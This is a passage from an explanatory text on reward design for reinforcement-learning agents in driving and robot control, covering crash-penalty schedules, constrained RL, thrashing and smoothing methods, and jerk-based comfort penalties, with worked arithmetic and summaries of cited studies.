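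If a car drives too cautiously, a designer may add a reward for speed. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a reward for avoiding collisions made its car too conservative, so it combines the collision penalty with a reward for high speed. The speed reward gets the car moving, but the crash penalty must then be larger to keep the car safe.

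### Raising the penalty as the driver improves

Knox and colleagues propose starting training with a small crash penalty and gradually raising it to its true value. The low early penalty is a form of shaping, and once the penalty reaches its true value, the best policy is the one the designer intended. They argue that an agent's difficulties early in training don't justify a permanently low penalty, because the reward function should describe the task, and how bad a crash is doesn't depend on how well the car drives.

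For the delivery car, setting off beats parking as long as

P < 500 + 1,000 × p/(1 − p)

where p is its current chance of arriving.

| Trips that end in arrival | Largest penalty at which driving still pays |
|---|---|
| 10% | 611 |
| 50% | 1,500 |
| 90% | 9,500 |
| 99% | 99,500 |
| 99.9% | 999,500 |

If the penalty stays below these values, the car always has an incentive to drive. Each tenfold cut in the crash rate allows a roughly tenfold larger penalty, so adding the same amount every hour would probably raise the penalty too quickly at the start or needlessly slowly at the end. A designer could instead measure the arrival rate and set the penalty based on it.

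Knox and colleagues suggest the schedule but don't test it. They also suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, which would avoid the lowest rows of the table.

Another approach is to train with many penalty sizes at once. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The penalty for hitting another vehicle at v m/s was C × (1 + 0.1v), where C was a random number between 0 and 1 that the car received as an input. Each waypoint on the route earned a reward of 0.25, and a car had at most eight. For a car with C = 1, the penalty for a collision at 10 m/s was 2, equal to the reward for all eight waypoints. With C = 0.1 it was 0.2, less than the reward for one waypoint. Sisask and colleagues report that some of the resulting drivers put avoiding collisions above everything else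 and others largely ignored them.

They randomised the penalty to fill the simulated streets with varied drivers. Because one network controls all the cars, the steering it learns with low penalties may also help it when the penalty is high. Randomising the penalty also lets the designer pick its value after training. Sisask and colleagues set it to the maximum for their tests in CARLA. Across three sets of routes, their better model was involved in 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian, a record broadly similar to that of the earlier system they were trying to reproduce.

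A high penalty doesn't help if the car can break the rule without triggering it. In the same project, a car lost reward for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only its own lane. The car sometimes swerved into the oncoming lane and drove around the line. These detours accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Raising the red-light penalty would have increased the incentive to take the detour.

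### Rare crashes disappear from training

As the car improves, it has fewer crashes to learn from. If the delivery car drives at 10 m/s and crashes once every 2,000 km, it crashes once every 2 million steps. Cornelisse and colleagues updated their policy in batches of 524,288 steps, and about three in four batches of that size would contain no crash. P has no direct effect on the updates from those batches, however large it is.

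Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) argue in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that agents with neural networks can forget that a catastrophe is bad. They studied DQN, which trains on a store of past experience. When the agent stops crashing, newer steps gradually replace the old crashes in that store. With no crashes left to train on, the network's value estimates for dangerous states can rise, and the agent can repeat its old mistakes. A large negative reward doesn't solve the problem, because it disappears from the store along with the crash. Keeping every past step only delays the problem, because crashes become an ever smaller share of the data.

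One example is a deliberately simple game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by 0.01 per turn, plus some random noise. The reward each turn is the player's current position, but going past either end means falling off and ending the episode. A player that hovers at 0.9 can keep getting a reward of about 0.9 per turn, so falling is never worthwhile. DQN quickly learned to avoid the edge, but with more training it collapsed into a policy that moved right from every position.

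The proposed remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability F of a catastrophe within the next few steps. It trains on equal numbers of states from two stores, one for states that came shortly before a catastrophe and one for safe states. The dangerous states stay in their store permanently, which is practical because catastrophes are rare. The method then subtracts λF from the target for each value estimate, where λ (lambda) sets the strength of the fear. In effect, the agent receives part of the crash penalty whenever it comes close to crashing.

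In Adventure Seeker, with λ = 40 and a warning period of five steps, all the agents with a fear model stopped falling off within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a five-step warning sometimes came too late to save the pole, so Lipton and colleagues extended the period to 20 steps. In every experiment, they raised λ gradually from 0 because this made training more stable, which gives some support to the idea of a penalty schedule. Simply replaying the catastrophes more often did not improve on ordinary DQN.

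The fear model had mixed effects on safety in three Atari games. Scores rose in all three, but in Seaquest, a submarine game, the agents lost lives about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that these agents may have been trading lives for points. If so, the penalty was again too small, since λ was only 0.5 in the Atari games.

A fear penalty can also make the best policy worse. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters dangerous states with probability at most ε, the penalty lowers average reward per step by at most λε. With λ = 40 and ε = 0.01, the loss could be as much as 0.4 per step. The guarantee is useful only if good behaviour keeps well away from danger. That isn't the case on a two-lane road, where a good driver passes within a metre or two of oncoming cars and one wrong turn of the wheel would cause a crash.

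### Choosing a crash rate instead of a penalty

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets an acceptable crash rate, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty during training to meet it. Alongside the reward, the designer defines a cost, such as 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. If D is the policy's expected cost per episode and d is the limit, the task is to maximise the expected return J subject to D ≤ d. With this cost and no discounting, D is the probability of a crash.

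A common way to solve this uses a multiplier λ, which is separate from the fear strength above. The policy is trained to maximise

J − λ(D − d)

For a given λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so this amounts to ordinary training with a crash penalty of λ. After each round of training, the algorithm updates the penalty:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(D − d))

Here α sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises when the car crashes more often than the limit allows and falls when it crashes less often.

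Take the race with a fast driver that crashes with probability 0.2, a limit of 0.01 and α = 1,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the agent always switches to whichever of the two drivers earns more. It starts with λ = 0 and drives fast, so λ rises by 190 per update. After 11 updates it reaches 2,090, just above the threshold of 2,000, and the agent starts driving carefully. It now never crashes, so λ falls by 10 per update until fast driving earns more again. From then on, the agent drives fast for one update in every 20, so its average crash rate is 0.2/20 = 0.01, which is the limit.

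The algorithm has found the right penalty without the designer having to calculate it, but it has met the limit only on average. If training stops on the wrong update, the designer gets a car that crashes in a fifth of its races. An agent that can adjust its speed smoothly may settle on a speed between the two, but the designer still needs to test the final policy separately.

The update rule can also leave the car parked early in training. Suppose the delivery car crashes on 95% of its trips, again with a limit of 0.01 and α = 1,000. A single update raises λ to 940, but driving has a higher expected reward than parking only while the penalty is below about 553. The car therefore parks, and λ takes 39 updates to fall far enough for it to drive again. Knox and colleagues' schedule keeps the penalty low while the car drives badly, whereas this rule raises it fastest then. A smaller α gives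 the car more time to learn before the penalty is high enough to make it park.

Very low limits are also hard to check. If the limit is one crash in 2,000 trips, a car that just meets it crashes about ten times in 20,000 trips, which is still a small sample for deciding whether to raise or lower λ.

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses predicted risk as the cost instead of waiting for crashes. The agent chooses a target speed and a position across the road, and a conventional planner turns these into a path. Another program predicts where nearby road users will go, estimates the probability of hitting them and combines it with the likely harm. Passing close to a cyclist therefore has a cost even without a collision. The algorithm raises or lowers λ to keep the total risk within its limit, and it trains more often on the rare high-risk moments. Li and Okhrin report that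 in tests on recorded traffic, the method reduced risk compared with baseline methods while maintaining driving performance.

A limit on predicted risk is only as reliable as the predictions, and it is harder to compare with human crash rates than a limit on crashes. Li and Okhrin's formula also discounts future costs, which can loosen the limit considerably. For example, if the discounted number of crashes were limited to 0.01 at γ = 0.99, a car that crashed 25 s into the drive on 12% of its trips would still comply.

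## Thrashing, rapid reversals of action

Thrashing is rapid switching between opposing actions that does not help with the task. For example, a car can meet a strict limit on crashes and still steer back and forth for the whole trip.

Thrashing is a pattern of actions, while jerk measures how quickly acceleration changes. Suppose the delivery car drifts 3.5 m into the next lane and back again every 10 s for no reason. It is thrashing, even though its sideways jerk never exceeds about 0.4 m/s³. A car that brakes once for a child and reaches a deceleration of 8 m/s² within 0.2 s has a jerk of 40 m/s³, but it isn't thrashing because it never reverses its action.

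### Weaving often costs nothing

Suppose the delivery car flips its steering between 0.1 rad (about 6°) left and 0.1 rad right at every step. At 10 m/s, with 2.7 m between its axles, its heading wobbles by about 1° either way, and its path is only 6 cm longer over the 1,000 m route. As with the car whose speed swung between 8 and 12 m/s, a progress reward gives it no incentive to stop flipping its steering.

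The same gap in the reward lets the simulated humanoids in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) "flail frenetically" and still score well. Equal rewards explain why thrashing persists through training, but other causes make it appear.

### Why the best action is often an extreme one

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, use a result from control theory to explain why trained agents so often choose actions at the limits of their range. Suppose the action a can take any value from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full throttle), and the state s changes at the rate

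f(s) + g(s)a

The agent collects a reward r(s) for the state and pays a cost c(a) for the action. At each moment, the best action maximises

r(s) − c(a) + p · (f(s) + g(s)a)

where p measures how much a small change in the state is worth over the rest of the run. Only two terms depend on the action, so the agent should maximise ka − c(a), where k = p · g(s). The answer depends on the cost:

- With no cost, the best action is 1 if k is positive and −1 if k is negative.
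- With a cost of |a|, it is 0 while k lies between −1 and 1, and an extreme otherwise.
- With a cost of a², it is k/2, cut off at −1 and 1.

If k falls from 0.1 to −0.1, the best action without a cost jumps from full throttle to full brake. With the squared cost, it moves only from 0.05 to −0.05. Adding a term that is linear in the action instead changes the value of k, but the best action is still full throttle or full brake.

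Engineers call this bang-bang control, and it is sometimes optimal. A car that must cover 100 m from rest and stop as soon as possible should accelerate fully, then brake fully, switching only once. Thrashing begins when k stays close to zero. For example, a car that can only accelerate or brake at 5 m/s² can hold an average of 10 m/s by alternating every 0.1 s, keeping its speed between 9.75 and 10.25 m/s. In continuous time, such a controller may have to switch infinitely often in a finite time, which control theorists call chattering. An agent that acts in fixed steps can switch at most once per step.

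Seyde and colleagues restricted four learning algorithms to the minimum and maximum action for each motor, to find out how much of standard control needs anything in between. They tested them on eight simulated tasks, including a running cheetah, a walking humanoid and a cart that swings a pole upright. Six of the tasks had no penalty for large actions. The restricted agents generally performed about as well as the ordinary ones. The exceptions included SAC on the two cart tasks and DreamerV2 on a task of spinning an object with a finger. Where the reward penalized large actions, the restricted agents also kept incurring the penalty while they balanced the pole, because they couldn't choose a small action.

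The unrestricted agents often used the extremes too, especially on the finger, walker and quadruped tasks. Seyde and colleagues also trained extreme-only agents to copy the ordinary ones, which worked well on every task tested except the humanoid. So high scores on these benchmarks are poor evidence that a policy controls its motors smoothly. The simulated bodies are heavy enough to average out rapid switching, and their motors don't wear out.

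### How small errors turn into reversals

An agent that chooses between separate actions, such as left and right, can thrash when the actions' values are nearly equal. Suppose steering left is worth 500.01 and steering right 500.00, and each estimate has a typical error of 0.1 that varies from state to state. The agent picks the worse action about 47% of the time. If the errors are independent between steps, it changes direction on about half of them, although each mistake lowers the expected return by only 0.01.

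Policies that output a steering angle directly can magnify small errors in their input. A policy that steers by 2 rad for each metre of distance from the lane centre turns a 5 cm measurement error into 0.1 rad of steering. If the error changes sign, so does the correction. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of input errors on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by adding noise of up to half the normal variation in each sensor reading. For a policy trained with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, the oscillation score rose from 1.16 to 1.94 and the return fell from 2,658 to 1,343.

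But thrashing can arise without noise. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues built a task in which an agent sees its distance from a target and chooses how far to move. The ideal policy is to move by exactly that distance. Their agents instead learned to push hard in one direction or the other, almost like a two-way switch, and oscillated around the target. Mysore and colleagues suspect that agents learn to oscillate early in training and then fail to unlearn it.

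Exploration adds reversals during training. Many methods draw new random noise at every step, so the commands jump about even if the policy's average output is steady. Designers usually switch this noise off when they deploy the policy, and training with it may even make the final policy smoother. Mysore and colleagues found that, in two of their four benchmark tasks, algorithms that train a stochastic policy had oscillation scores roughly three to five times lower than the others. They tentatively attribute this to better exploration.

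Very short time steps make thrashing worse. At 10 m/s, 0.1 rad of steering turns the delivery car by about 2° in 0.1 s but only 0.2° in 0.01 s. A single wrong action matters less when the step is shorter, so the values of opposite actions are closer together. The agent also has more chances to switch between them. Mysore and colleagues found that networks acting much faster than the machine could respond seemed more prone to unsteady control.

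### Oscillation on real machines

Mysore and colleagues measured the cost of thrashing on a racing drone whose controller had to match the rotation speeds commanded by a pilot. They scored oscillation by splitting the motor signal into frequencies:

Sm = 2/(n f_s) × (M₁f₁ + M₂f₂ + … + M_n f_n)

Here M₁ is the strength of the signal at frequency f₁, and f_s is the number of samples per second. A constant command scores 0, and fast oscillation scores higher than slow oscillation of the same size. Scores from different tasks aren't comparable.

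The table gives results from real flights. Neuroflight is an earlier learned controller whose designers had tuned its reward heavily to encourage smooth flight. PID is a conventional feedback controller. CAPS, the method Mysore and colleagues proposed, adds two smoothing terms to training. The table also shows results for each term on its own.

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Oscillation score × 1,000 |
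|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| Smoothing over time only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Smoothing across similar states only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS (both) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

Neuroflight followed the pilot's commands accurately but drew nearly five times as much current as CAPS, and its oscillations could overheat the motors. CAPS had a tracking error almost 80% larger. The CAPS agents also had a simpler reward, so these differences may not come from smoothing alone. Still, the comparison shows that a reward tuned for smoothness in simulation can fail to produce smooth control on hardware.

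Ahn and colleagues found a similar gap with a Franka robot arm that had to hold its hand near a target for one second. An ordinary PPO policy had an oscillation score of 4.3 in simulation and 6.1 on the real arm. Its success rate at staying within 5 cm fell from 88.5% to 2.8%, or one target in 36. Thrashing can't account for the whole drop, because a smoothed policy that always succeeded in simulation succeeded only 16.7% of the time on the real arm. The difference between the policies was much clearer with a looser limit of 10 cm, where the ordinary policy succeeded 8.3% of the time and the smoothed one 72.2%.

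### Charging for changes of action

The obvious remedy is to put a price on thrashing, but a penalty on the wrong quantity misses it. One of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined deducts half the square of the steering angle. Compare a car that holds 0.1 rad round a long bend with one that swings between 0.1 and −0.1 rad at every step:

- Penalty on half the squared angle: 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005 per step for both cars
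- Penalty on the squared change in angle: 0 for the steady car, and 0.2² = 0.04 per step for the swinging car

Penalizing the steering angle discourages steering around a bend as much as it discourages thrashing. Penalizing the change in angle subtracts 40 from the swinging car's reward over 1,000 steps, compared with the 1,000 it earns for progress, and subtracts nothing from the steady car's reward after it has turned the wheel. It also barely discourages emergency swerves, since a sudden swerve of 0.3 rad loses 0.09, as much as the car earns for 9 cm of progress.

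To learn from this penalty, the agent needs its previous action as part of the state. Suppose it can't observe that action, which is equally likely to have been 0.1 or −0.1. Choosing 0.1 now costs either 0 or 0.04, and so does choosing −0.1. On average, both cost 0.02, so the agent has no reason to repeat itself. More generally, the average cost of an action a is

½(a − 0.1)² + ½(a + 0.1)² = a² + 0.01

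The penalty on changes in action has become a penalty on large actions, which fails on the bend. Seyde and colleagues therefore added the previous action to the state when they penalised changes.

The penalty has little effect on slow weaving. The car that drifts across a lane and back every 10 s steers by only about 0.02 rad and changes its steering gradually, so its total penalty over the route is less than 0.001. The penalty also makes the car a little slower to respond, because spreading a turn over many steps reduces the penalty. Moving the wheel by 0.2 rad in one step adds a penalty of 0.04, while moving it in ten equal steps adds 0.004 in total.

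The side effects are more serious with a sparse reward. If the delivery car earns 1 only for arriving, a beginner that thrashes loses up to 40 on a full-length trip, while a parked car that keeps its wheel still loses nothing. Seyde and colleagues saw this problem in sparse versions of their tasks with a penalty on large actions. Agents that could choose small actions or none minimised the penalty and never found the reward. Agents restricted to extreme actions solved the tasks because they could not reduce the penalty. Ahn and colleagues, citing earlier work, add that penalties on action changes can even increase oscillation when rewards are sparse.

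Dense rewards avoid that problem, but penalising actions can still reduce performance. When Seyde and colleagues penalised both the size of actions and the changes between them, a simulated quadruped moved more smoothly but could score lower on its original reward. Its resistance to faulty sensors improved only slightly.

### Lane-change penalties

A designer can discourage slow weaving by penalising each lane change. Two of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied do this, with penalties of 0.01 and 0.25 per lane change. A delivery car that changes lanes every 5 s would lose 0.2 or 5 over its 100 s trip. Either loss would make it score lower than a car that stays in its lane, if their rewards were otherwise equal.

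The 0.25 penalty probably deters lane changes less than the 0.01 penalty, despite being larger. In the paper with the 0.01 penalty, each step lasts 2 s, and the reward falls by 0.01 per step for each 1% by which the car misses its target speed. A lane change that brings the car 1% closer to that speed therefore takes 2 s to offset its penalty. In the highway study, which uses the 0.25 penalty, a lane change that gains 0.8 km/h, or 1% of the car's top speed, would offset its penalty in 0.42 s at the assumed 30 steps per second.

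The highway reward also gives 0.5 for overtaking another vehicle. If the car pulls out, overtakes and pulls back in, the penalties for its two lane changes exactly cancel that bonus. If it passes one vehicle per lane change, it gains a net 0.25 each time, so it can increase its total reward by weaving through traffic.

Knox and colleagues objected that these penalties discourage evasive moves, but how much they do so depends on the crash penalty. On the highway, the crash penalty is 10, so an evasive lane change is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a crash by more than 2.5 percentage points. The threshold is lower if the driving reward lost in a crash is also counted. In the paper with the 0.01 penalty, the reward has no collision term and a crash doesn't end the episode, so the agent loses reward by giving a wobbling cyclist more room, unless moving over also helps the car keep its speed.

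### Smoothing the policy itself

A designer might instead filter the agent's commands, as engineers often do with conventional controllers. Mysore and colleagues found this unreliable. A filter makes the machine respond differently than it did when the network was trained. On their simple target task, two filters caused mild overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused a complete loss of control. Training with the filter in place also failed unless the agent could observe the recent history, for much the same reason that an action-change penalty requires the previous action.

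CAPS leaves both the reward and the commands alone and changes the objective used to train the policy:

J − λ_T × |π(s_t) − π(s_(t+1))| − λ_S × |π(s_t) − π(s̄)|

J is the usual training objective, and π(s_t) is the action the policy chooses in the state at step t. The λ_T term penalises differences between the actions chosen in consecutive states. The λ_S term penalises differences between the actions chosen in the current state and in s̄, a slightly disturbed copy of it, so the policy becomes less sensitive to sensor noise. Each term compares two outputs of the same network, so the agent doesn't need its previous action as an input, and the smoothing doesn't depend on accurate value estimates.

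CAPS reduced oscillation in all 16 combinations of four benchmark tasks and four algorithms, but it often slowed the agent's response. With the DDPG algorithm, the average return on a pendulum task fell from −146 to −188. On Ant, a four-legged robot, average returns rose with every algorithm, though results varied widely between training runs.

Later work disagrees about which smoothing terms are necessary. Ahn and colleagues argue that smoothing over time is enough. If two similar states can lead to the same next state, this smoothing pulls both of their actions towards the next state's action, and so towards each other. They prove that the average squared difference between two such actions is at most twice the average squared difference between consecutive actions. Smoothing over time helps with sensor noise only if similar states often share next states.

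The CATS method steadily raises the strength of the time term from zero during training. On Ant, SAC agents averaged a return of 3,656 without smoothing, 2,572 with the term at full strength throughout, 3,129 at half strength and 4,251 with the gradual increase. As with a crash penalty, an agent seems to learn more easily when it can master the task before the full restriction applies.

CATS lowered oscillation by an average of 63% across five tasks and two algorithms. In a separate timing test, it lengthened training by about 20%. CATS had an advantage over CAPS and three other methods because Ahn and colleagues tuned it to be as smooth as possible without a clear loss of return, but ran those four with settings from an earlier paper.

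Ko, Goo and Hong (2026), in *DAMPER*, report a less favourable trade-off. Their method computes one parameter change to improve the return and another to smooth the actions. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the smoothing change that opposes the return. Oscillation fell in all 12 combinations of task and algorithm, but some returns fell too. On the Hopper task with the algorithm TD3, the oscillation score fell from 3.06 to 0.24 and the return from 3,604 to 3,078. Without the conflict check, the oscillation score fell to 0.05, but the return fell to 317. A robot that hardly moves scores very well on smoothness, so designers need to report the task metric as well.

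The choice of smoothing term also matters. Grad-CAPS, a successor to CAPS, penalises changes in the rate at which actions change, so it doesn't penalise a steady turn of the wheel. *Athena-WBC* (2026) compared the two on a humanoid that had to reproduce 4,319 movement clips. Without smoothing, the robot's actions contained more high-frequency energy than a reference controller's on 4,309 of the clips. CAPS improved tracking most, but its actions were smoother than the reference controller's on only 584 clips, while those of Grad-CAPS were smoother on most clips. In the same study, smoothness penalties in the reward made the robot follow the movements less closely.

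### Holding each action for longer

A simpler remedy is to have the agent choose actions less often. In the driving paper with the penalty on steering angle, the agent holds each action for four frames, or 0.4 s, and receives the sum of the four rewards. This cuts the maximum reversal rate from 10 per second to 2.5.

Holding each action for four steps also makes each reversal have a larger effect. If the delivery car swings between 0.1 and −0.1 rad every 0.4 s instead of every 0.1 s, its heading wobbles by about 4° either way and its path grows by about 90 cm instead of 6 cm. The difference in value between good and bad steering grows, so the agent can distinguish them more easily. The 1,000-step route takes only 250 decisions, which also makes a sparse reward easier to reach. If the designer applies the discount factor once per decision, as that paper did, the agent looks four times as far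 ahead in seconds.

Holding an action for longer slows the car's reactions. A car at 20 m/s can travel 8 m before it can respond to a new hazard. Another of the ten papers, on crossing intersections, lets some actions last for two, four or eight steps of 0.2 s each. At 20 m/s, a car that commits to the longest of these travels 32 m before it can choose another action.

Some methods avoid a fixed delay by letting the agent decide at each step whether to repeat its last action or choose a new one. Ahn and colleagues caution that such mechanisms can add settings to tune and make training slower and harder to implement. Another option is to have the agent choose a limited change in steering angle at each step. At 0.02 rad per step, a swing from 0.1 to −0.1 rad takes ten steps, so the car can't reverse its steering every 0.1 s. But the limit also applies in emergencies, so a 0.3 rad swerve to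 avoid a child who runs into the road would take 1.5 s.

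## Jerk, harsh changes in acceleration

A car that never thrashes can still make its passengers lurch if it presses the accelerator or the brake too suddenly. Jerk measures that suddenness. A designer can compute it from a log of speeds by taking differences twice:

a_t = (v_t − v_(t−1)) / Δt

j_t = (a_t − a_(t−1)) / Δt

Here v is speed, a is acceleration, j is jerk and Δt is the time between readings. If the delivery car logs speeds of 10.0, 10.0 and 10.3 m/s at intervals of 0.1 s, its acceleration jumps from 0 to 3 m/s² and its jerk is 30 m/s³. If its acceleration instead rises steadily from 0 to 3 m/s² over one second, its jerk is 3 m/s³.

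The calculation magnifies errors because it divides by 0.1 s twice. An error of 0.01 m/s in one speed reading can shift the computed jerk by 2 m/s³. Researchers therefore often smooth the log first, but smoothing also makes real jolts look milder. Averaging the acceleration over 1 s turns the sudden jump into a one-second ramp, which lowers its computed jerk from 30 m/s³ to 3 m/s³.

### What happens without a comfort term

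A plain progress reward neither penalises nor rewards the delivery car for jolts, but under time pressure, jolts increase the reward. Suppose the race car starts from rest, accelerates at 3 m/s² and then holds 10 m/s. If it builds up to 3 m/s² over a second instead of a single time step, it covers about 4.4 m less over the race and so earns about 4.4 fewer points. Harder acceleration and later braking also gain distance, so the best policy accelerates as hard and brakes as late as the car and its tyres allow.

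*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) lists nine driving papers that left comfort out of the reward, but only six papers that penalised high acceleration and three that penalised jerk.

Ignoring comfort can also make a car look safer than it is. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) argues that many driving simulators let a car accelerate and steer in ways no passenger would tolerate. Policies trained in these simulators then use abrupt, last-second manoeuvres to avoid collisions, so their safety scores partly reflect how permissive the simulator is.

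### How much jerk passengers accept

Published comfort limits differ widely. *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023) cites three earlier sets, from ISO 22179 (a standard for adaptive cruise control), Hoberock's 1976 survey of public transport, and Förstberg's 2000 study of sideways motion in Swedish trains. The nuPlan benchmark for driving software, documented in Motional's *nuplan-devkit*, takes its limits from recordings of expert drivers. Li and Okhrin use another set to judge their trained cars.

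| Source of the limit | Acceleration (m/s²) | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 22179 | 2 to 4 forwards, 3.5 to 5 braking, depending on speed | 2.5 to 5 (negative jerk), depending on speed |
| Hoberock | 1.08 to 1.47 | 2.94 |
| Förstberg, 50% threshold | 1.18 sideways | 0.6 sideways |
| nuPlan | 2.40 forwards, 4.05 braking, 4.89 sideways | 4.13 lengthways, 8.37 in all directions combined |
| Li and Okhrin | 1 comfortable, 2 tolerable | 1 comfortable, 1 to 3 less so |

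The jerk limits differ by a factor of 14, partly because they are based on different things. nuPlan's limits describe how expert drivers drive, which may not be how passengers like to be driven. According to de Winkel and colleagues, the ISO standard gives no empirical grounds for its values. The choice of filter also affects the result. With a different filter, Förstberg's study gave a jerk threshold of 1.18 m/s³.

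De Winkel and colleagues asked 23 people to sit with their eyes closed in a moving simulator, built from the front half of a car, and rate the comfort of 136 short pulses of motion. Discomfort rose with peak acceleration for 22 of the 23. For forward motion, the average "so-so" range ended at 1.23 m/s², and anything above 2.12 m/s² counted as "terrible". The 2.12 m/s² threshold is slightly above the strongest pulse they tested, 2 m/s², but still below nuPlan's limit for forward acceleration.

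Higher jerk made the pulses slightly less uncomfortable on average, reducing discomfort for 12 people and increasing it for six. The pulses with higher jerk were also shorter, so this result doesn't show that passengers enjoy jolts. At a peak acceleration of 1.1 m/s², raising the peak jerk of a smooth pulse from 8 to 15 m/s³ shortens it from 0.86 to 0.46 s. Some participants said that the shortest pulses were over too quickly to matter, while others disliked the stronger kick. The experiment did not test the near-instant jumps in acceleration that occur in abrupt braking.

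The participants also tolerated about 0.25 m/s² less acceleration sideways than forwards. *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, which compared users' ratings with the motion of automated cars, found that sideways and rotational motion affected comfort more than forward and backward motion. A penalty on forward and backward jerk alone therefore misses much of what makes a ride unpleasant.

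### Absolute and squared penalties

A jerk penalty can use either the absolute size of the jerk or its square. For a car that reaches 3 m/s², the totals over time are:

- Absolute jerk: 30 × 0.1 s = 3 for the sudden start, and 3 × 1 s = 3 for the gentle one
- Squared jerk: 30² × 0.1 s = 90 for the sudden start, and 3² × 1 s = 9 for the gentle one

More generally, building up to an acceleration A at a steady rate over T seconds adds A to the absolute total and A²/T to the squared total. The absolute total doesn't depend on T, so its penalty is the same for a gradual build-up as for a sudden one. It discourages high peaks and repeated swings, since it grows with every rise and fall in acceleration, but in the race the sudden start still gains 4.4 m at no extra penalty.

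The squared penalty outweighs that gain when its weight w is above 4.4/81, or about 0.054, because the sudden start adds 81 more to the squared total than the gentle one. But the car's acceleration can also build up over a time between those two. With w = 0.054 and peak acceleration fixed at 3 m/s², the best build-up takes only about 0.3 s. The weight has to be about 0.53 for a full second to be best.

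A penalty on squared jerk doesn't protect passengers from strong acceleration that builds up slowly. A car that holds its jerk at 1 m/s³ for 5 s reaches an acceleration of 5 m/s² but adds only 5 to the total squared jerk, less than the gentle start does. Acceleration therefore needs its own penalty. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) penalises both jerk and acceleration, scales each penalty to between −1 and 0, and penalises speeding up more than slowing down.

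Published rewards use both forms. Li and Okhrin add up the longitudinal jerk along each planned path without squaring it. Their planner also fits each path with a polynomial that keeps acceleration continuous, which already smooths the ride. Most of their agents stayed within the study's comfort limits, but every agent was trained with the jerk penalty, so the results don't separate its effect from the planner's.

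*Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) divides jerk by its largest expected value, which is the maximum acceleration of 8 m/s² divided by the step length, or 80 m/s³ for a 0.1 s step. A jerk of 2 m/s³ then lowers the reward by less than 0.01, because the formula also averages the jerk term with two others. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) does not penalize jerk below 2 m/s³ and uses its unsquared value above that. The threshold gives the car some reason to change acceleration gradually, since building up to 3 m/s² over 1.6 s brings no penalty.

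As printed, neither formula takes the absolute value of the jerk, so negative jerk would offset positive jerk and a rough ride could receive little or no penalty. The formulas are presumably meant to use the size of the jerk, but anyone who copies them into code should check.

*Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021) divides jerk by a comfortable value of 2 m/s³ and squares the result. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) subtracts the square of the jerk, without scaling it first, when the passenger asks for comfort. Its speed term adds at most 1.5 per step, so if the jerk is in m/s³, a jerk above about 1.2 m/s³ subtracts more in that step than driving at the speed limit adds.

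### When smoothness costs too much

*Anti-Jerk On-Ramp Merging Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares cars trained with and without a jerk penalty. A simulated car had to join a main road from a slip road, and the paper plots one test episode for each of three weights:

| Jerk weight | Ride | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Very noisy acceleration and jerk | Merged ahead of traffic |
| 0.00075 | Much smoother | Merged behind traffic |
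| 0.015 | Too little control action | Collision |

The paper suggests that the heavy penalty probably kept the last car from acting strongly enough to avoid the collision. The second and third cars started from similar positions, which makes comparing them fairer. But single episodes can't establish how often each policy crashes or how much speed it gives up.

An excessive penalty can also stop an agent from attempting the task. Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, demonstrate this with a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. At each step, the cost is

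α² + wτ²

where α is the angle from upright, τ is the motor's torque and w is the weight on effort. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and sets τ = θα. Hämäläinen and colleagues found the best policy near θ = −0.1, where the motor pushes the pendulum back towards upright. They found a second, false optimum near θ = 0, where the motor does nothing and the pendulum hangs down.

A larger w makes hanging still more competitive because it raises only the cost of applying torque. A pendulum hanging still has an angle of π, so its cost is π² ≈ 9.9 per step for any w. At θ = −0.1, the torque is a tenth of the angle, so the cost per step is α²(1 + 0.01w). If the squared angle averages 1 under this policy, the average cost is 1.01 at w = 1, 2 at w = 100 and 11 at w = 1,000, which is more than the cost of hanging still.

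The weight can cause problems well before that. As w grows, the gap in value between the two optima shrinks relative to the gap between them and the surrounding policies, so a search that samples widely is more likely to settle on the false one. A method that improves the policy in small steps may reach either optimum, depending on where it starts. Hämäläinen and colleagues compare the limp pendulum to a simulated humanoid that lies on the ground to save effort, which they say is easy to produce by penalizing effort too heavily.

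### Raising the weight during training

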